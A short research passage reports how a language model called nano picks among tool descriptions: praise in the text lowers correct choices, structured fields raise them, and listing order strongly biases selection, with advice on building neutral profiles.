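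In the trials with numerical limits, nano chose the adequate tool 49% of the time when the descriptions were ordinary prose with praise, and 84% when the praise was removed. Putting the capabilities and limits in separate labelled fields as well raised this to 88%. When the descriptions were identical, the tool listed first got about 72 percentage points more of the choices. Someone assembling profiles for a language model to read could therefore put the maker's facts about languages and size in fixed fields beside independently measured scores, leave out the praise and vary the order of the candidates.
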